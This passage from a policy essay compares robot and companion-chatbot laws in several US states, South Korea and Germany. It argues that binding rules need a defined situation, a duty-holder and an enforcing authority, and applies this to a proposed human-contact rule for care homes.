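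Other states define companions differently. Five of the twelve laws, including Colorado's, cover any bot that simulates human conversation, so a robot doesn't need to build a relationship to fall under them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, New York's law refers to whether a system remembers the user and starts conversations unprompted. A robot does both if it remembers a resident's grandchildren and asks about them without being prompted.

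### A situation, a duty-holder and an authority

South Korea offers the best comparison, because a single act contains both a failed attempt to turn values into binding requirements and a successful one. The charter was to cover all civilian robots and everyone who makes or uses them, and no office had to check compliance. The pavement rules concern one place, one applicant and one certificate. Only the pavement rules became binding, which may have been because companies wanted access to the pavements and had a reason to accept conditions, whereas the charter offered them nothing in return. Culture and legal tradition can't explain the different outcomes, since both cases are South Korean. The German permit works similarly, because a manufacturer can't put a driverless vehicle into service without it.

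California's toy ban covers a narrow situation and makes clear who must comply, but it has no dedicated enforcement authority. It is enforced through a clause of SB 243 that lets people sue only if they have suffered an injury. If a shop sells a banned bear and the child is not harmed, her parents have no claim under that clause. Prosecutors may be able to use California's general law against unfair competition, but nobody is specifically assigned to look for such toys. SB 1119 is stronger here because prosecutors can act without waiting for an injured child's family to sue.

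Rules written for narrow situations also leave out people with similar claims. The German parliament could agree on a rule about personal features partly because it concerned a split second in traffic, but the rule leaves out a pedestrian whose injury isn't life-threatening. The Californian legislature could agree to forbid chatbots from claiming emotions because the users were children, which leaves out an old woman who believes her robot loves her. Legislators may also choose narrow rules because a frightening case has already led them to agree, and then the narrowness is as much a result of the agreement as a cause of it.

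A rule on human contact in care homes could meet all three conditions. The situation might be a resident who can't leave her room without help. The duty-holder would be the home, because the robot's maker doesn't control the staff. The authority would be the inspectorate that already visits the home and reads its records. The rule might require half an hour of conversation with a person every day, not counting time with a robot. Legislators would still have to justify the half hour, decide what happens when a resident would rather be left alone, and find the money for the staff.
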